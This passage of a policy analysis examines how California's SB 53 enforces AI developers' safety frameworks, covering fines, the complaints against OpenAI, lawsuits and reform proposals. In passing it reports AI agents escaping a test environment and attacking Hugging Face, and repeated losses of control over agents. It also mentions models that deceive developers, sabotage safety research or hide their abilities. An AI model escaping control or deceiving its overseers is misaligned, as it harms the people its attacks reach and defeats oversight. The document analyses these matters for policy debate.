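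The ban on false statements has an exception for those made reasonably and in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework does not. A company that broke its own promise because it honestly misread it would therefore not clearly be excused, although a court might set a lower fine.

The company could also change the promise. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. It doesn't need approval or advance notice, and the act sets no standard for judging the justification. Heron's developer could therefore cut the four weeks to one just before a release and publish the change and its justification up to 30 days later. The attorney general might argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but the act doesn't settle the point.

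### Incidents and whistleblowers

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The state concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold in these rules, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the act's four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after a model's weights are stolen or tampered with, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

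The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The state evidently was not persuaded that this covered hundreds of agents breaking out of a test environment. Someone could argue that the breakout came close, but they would have to show deception as well as escape. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

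Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents that contains only anonymised and combined information.

Employees can report other problems. The act protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who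 makes one.

The act's rules on proof favour the employee. If a safety researcher reports a skipped test and loses their job, they need to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act protects only reports made to listed recipients, which do not include outside evaluators. A researcher who took the same concern to METR would need another source of protection.

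### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the framework rules cover, takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes about 53 minutes.

Suppose three more weeks of red-teaming would cost Heron's developer $50 million in lost sales. Skipping the test would save the company at least $49 million, even if it were certain to pay the full fine for one violation. If the chance of being caught were only 50 percent, the fine would have to exceed $100 million for skipping the test to lose money on average. A court might find several violations, and the company might also lose customers or staff. But the fine alone is too small to deter a company with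 a valuable product to launch.

Late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The same changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, kept assessments of internal models out of public view and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They may have had to weaken it to pass any law at all. CSIS, a Washington research institute, observes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI failed while more moderate ones passed.

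### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and legislators amended it in 2026. The table compares California's and New York's laws with the EU's AI Act.

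| Law | Who judges | Main powers | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Fines for breaking the act or the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A court, if the attorney general sues, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Fines, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
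| EU, AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Demanding documents, testing models, and ordering a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the change postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

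The EU's law also differs by imposing a duty that applies whatever a company's own documents promise. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. A company that signs the Code of Practice writes a framework to help show that it meets this duty. If Heron's developer promised only to test "as appropriate", California's attorney general would have trouble proving a breach, but the European Commission could still ask whether the testing was good enough. The Commission only gained the power to impose fines for this in August 2026, so companies have had little chance to learn how strictly it will judge them.

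### Why vague promises are safer

When the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, the company can lower its legal risk by writing weaker commitments. Suppose two developers each give an outside red team two weeks with a new model. The first had promised four weeks in its framework, and the second had promised "external testing where appropriate". Both took the same precaution, but only the first can be fined. If the first developer responds to that risk, its next framework will probably be as vague as the second's.

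The same reasoning affects how companies divide their promises between voluntary and compliance frameworks, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. SB 53 can still apply to an ambitious promise moved into the voluntary framework, because it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If a company advertised a promise to halt development while privately planning to ignore it, the attorney general could argue that the promise was misleading. That would be harder than proving a breach, because breaking a promise later doesn't by itself make it false.

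The act also gives the attorney general some grounds to challenge vague frameworks. A company can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes. A framework that only promised to "take risks seriously" would hardly describe how the company defines its thresholds, as the act requires. The attorney general would have a weaker case against a framework that covered all ten subjects but hedged each promise with "may" or "as needed", because it would contain the required descriptions.

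### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards were supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

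OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the model's safety report.

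The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and one of its earlier, less advanced models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

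The critics' reading fits the text better. The framework's table of requirements calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys a High cyber model internally on a large scale, and makes no exception for models with limited autonomy. OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour has less opportunity to carry out a secret plan. But that would justify rewriting the requirement, which OpenAI had not done. The company might have a separate defence if too few of its own staff were using the model for this to count as large-scale deployment.

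If OpenAI's clarification added a new condition, it was arguably a material modification of the framework, and OpenAI should have published a revised text with a justification. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish, so companies will usually prefer to call such statements clarifications.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. As of early December 2026, no official finding on the complaint is known. In those ten months OpenAI has released several more capable models, including Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity. Other companies still don't know whether they can rely on their own reading of an unclear promise.

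Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI, this time under the compliance framework the company had published in May. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

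OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. This response partly addresses cybersecurity, because OpenAI had published Astra's Critical rating, which roughly corresponds to the compliance framework's top tier. It doesn't address loss of control, which is one of the compliance framework's main risks and, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment under the Preparedness Framework.

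This complaint is easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have broken the act's requirement to publish a summary of the results. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, and several times higher if it counted each missing tier separately.

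xAI could not face the same complaint, because its framework contains no tiers to assign. OpenAI exposed itself by being more specific, so its lawyers might now reasonably advise it to remove the tiers. The attorney general could discourage that by treating an unexplained loss of detail as a material modification and examining the company's justification, although the act doesn't empower him to reject it.

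### Consumer protection law

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it knowingly ran dangerous ones in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that it broke its own internal policies.

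These laws suit the case better than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so it can apply to a misleading blog post as well as to a framework. It can also apply to harm far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the company promised. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's only stated remedy for breaking a framework is a fine.

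The fines could be small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count the people whom misleading statements reached, which would make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

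The investigation suggests that getting information from a company is hard even with legal powers. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of responding with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet, but they support a criticism that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) made before the act took effect. The advocacy group wrote that the act had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

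Other states have also used laws that predate the frameworks. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for deceptive practices, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama issued a subpoena and, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company.

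The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, is also investigating. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports in early October that the commission was likely to escalate its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Later that month, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The commission can act against a deceptive safety claim even if the claim appears only in a voluntary framework, so companies can't avoid its scrutiny by leaving ambitious promises out of their compliance documents.

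Private groups can also use California's Unfair Competition Law. In November, the advocacy organisation Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want a court to stop the companies from further developing the most advanced models.

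That is a much more drastic remedy than a fine. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private parties, unlike the attorney general, generally have to show that the conduct cost them money or property. If the plaintiffs can show this, the court will have to decide what counts as an unfair way to build AI, with little precedent to guide it. A judge might find it easier to enforce a clear standard that a legislature had written.

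### Proposals for a stronger law

Defenders of SB 53 see self-written frameworks as a way for governments to learn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes a dilemma in which legislating early may lock in bad policy but waiting may leave the public exposed. The act addresses this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Each year of disclosures should then help legislators write better rules.

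This is a good argument for the "trust" half of the approach. The "verify" half is weaker, because SB 53 gives the state no inspectors, no routine access to models and no right to test them. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors call the act a first step and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat how detailed a framework should be as an open question for those who implement the act. Some contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

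OpenAI itself asked in August 2026 for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request makes it harder for OpenAI to object to reform in principle, but it could still oppose particular amendments.

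In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November and are summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more incidents, and maintain a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

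These changes would address the weakness that the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint exposed. If the state's baseline required safeguards against misalignment for every model with High cyber capability, OpenAI could not have added a condition about autonomy on its own. If the baseline included that condition, an independent tester, rather than OpenAI's own experts, would have judged the model's autonomy before release. The shutdown power in the headline of CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) would have made no difference, because nobody claimed that the model was causing an emergency.

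A state baseline also has risks, because officials could choose a test that soon becomes useless, or companies could treat the minimum as all they need to do. The state also needs qualified people to do the testing. California has begun to prepare for that with two laws that Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

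On 7 December, legislators introduced the first bills to follow the recommendations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports AB 1, which he thinks would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. He also endorses the much more aggressive SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies can devote to AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. He expects good objections to some of its provisions and writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier.

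A few smaller amendments would also help. Legislators could require a company to publish any change or clarification before it releases the affected model. They could tell courts to interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. And they could tie the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does. Companies could still make weak promises, but they would gain less from making unclear ones.

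### Federal access before release

The federal government has relied on access to models instead of the companies' frameworks. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

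Losing its best products for almost three weeks probably hurts a company more than a $1 million fine. But the government didn't need to show that Anthropic had broken a promise in its framework, and export controls are a poor tool for enforcing such promises. The Information reported in November that the administration has also refused to release information about the voluntary arrangement. So outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what result would lead it to object.

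Congress could also take much of this authority away from the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so if Congress passed the draft as written, California might lose the power to enforce companies' frameworks before any court had ruled on one.
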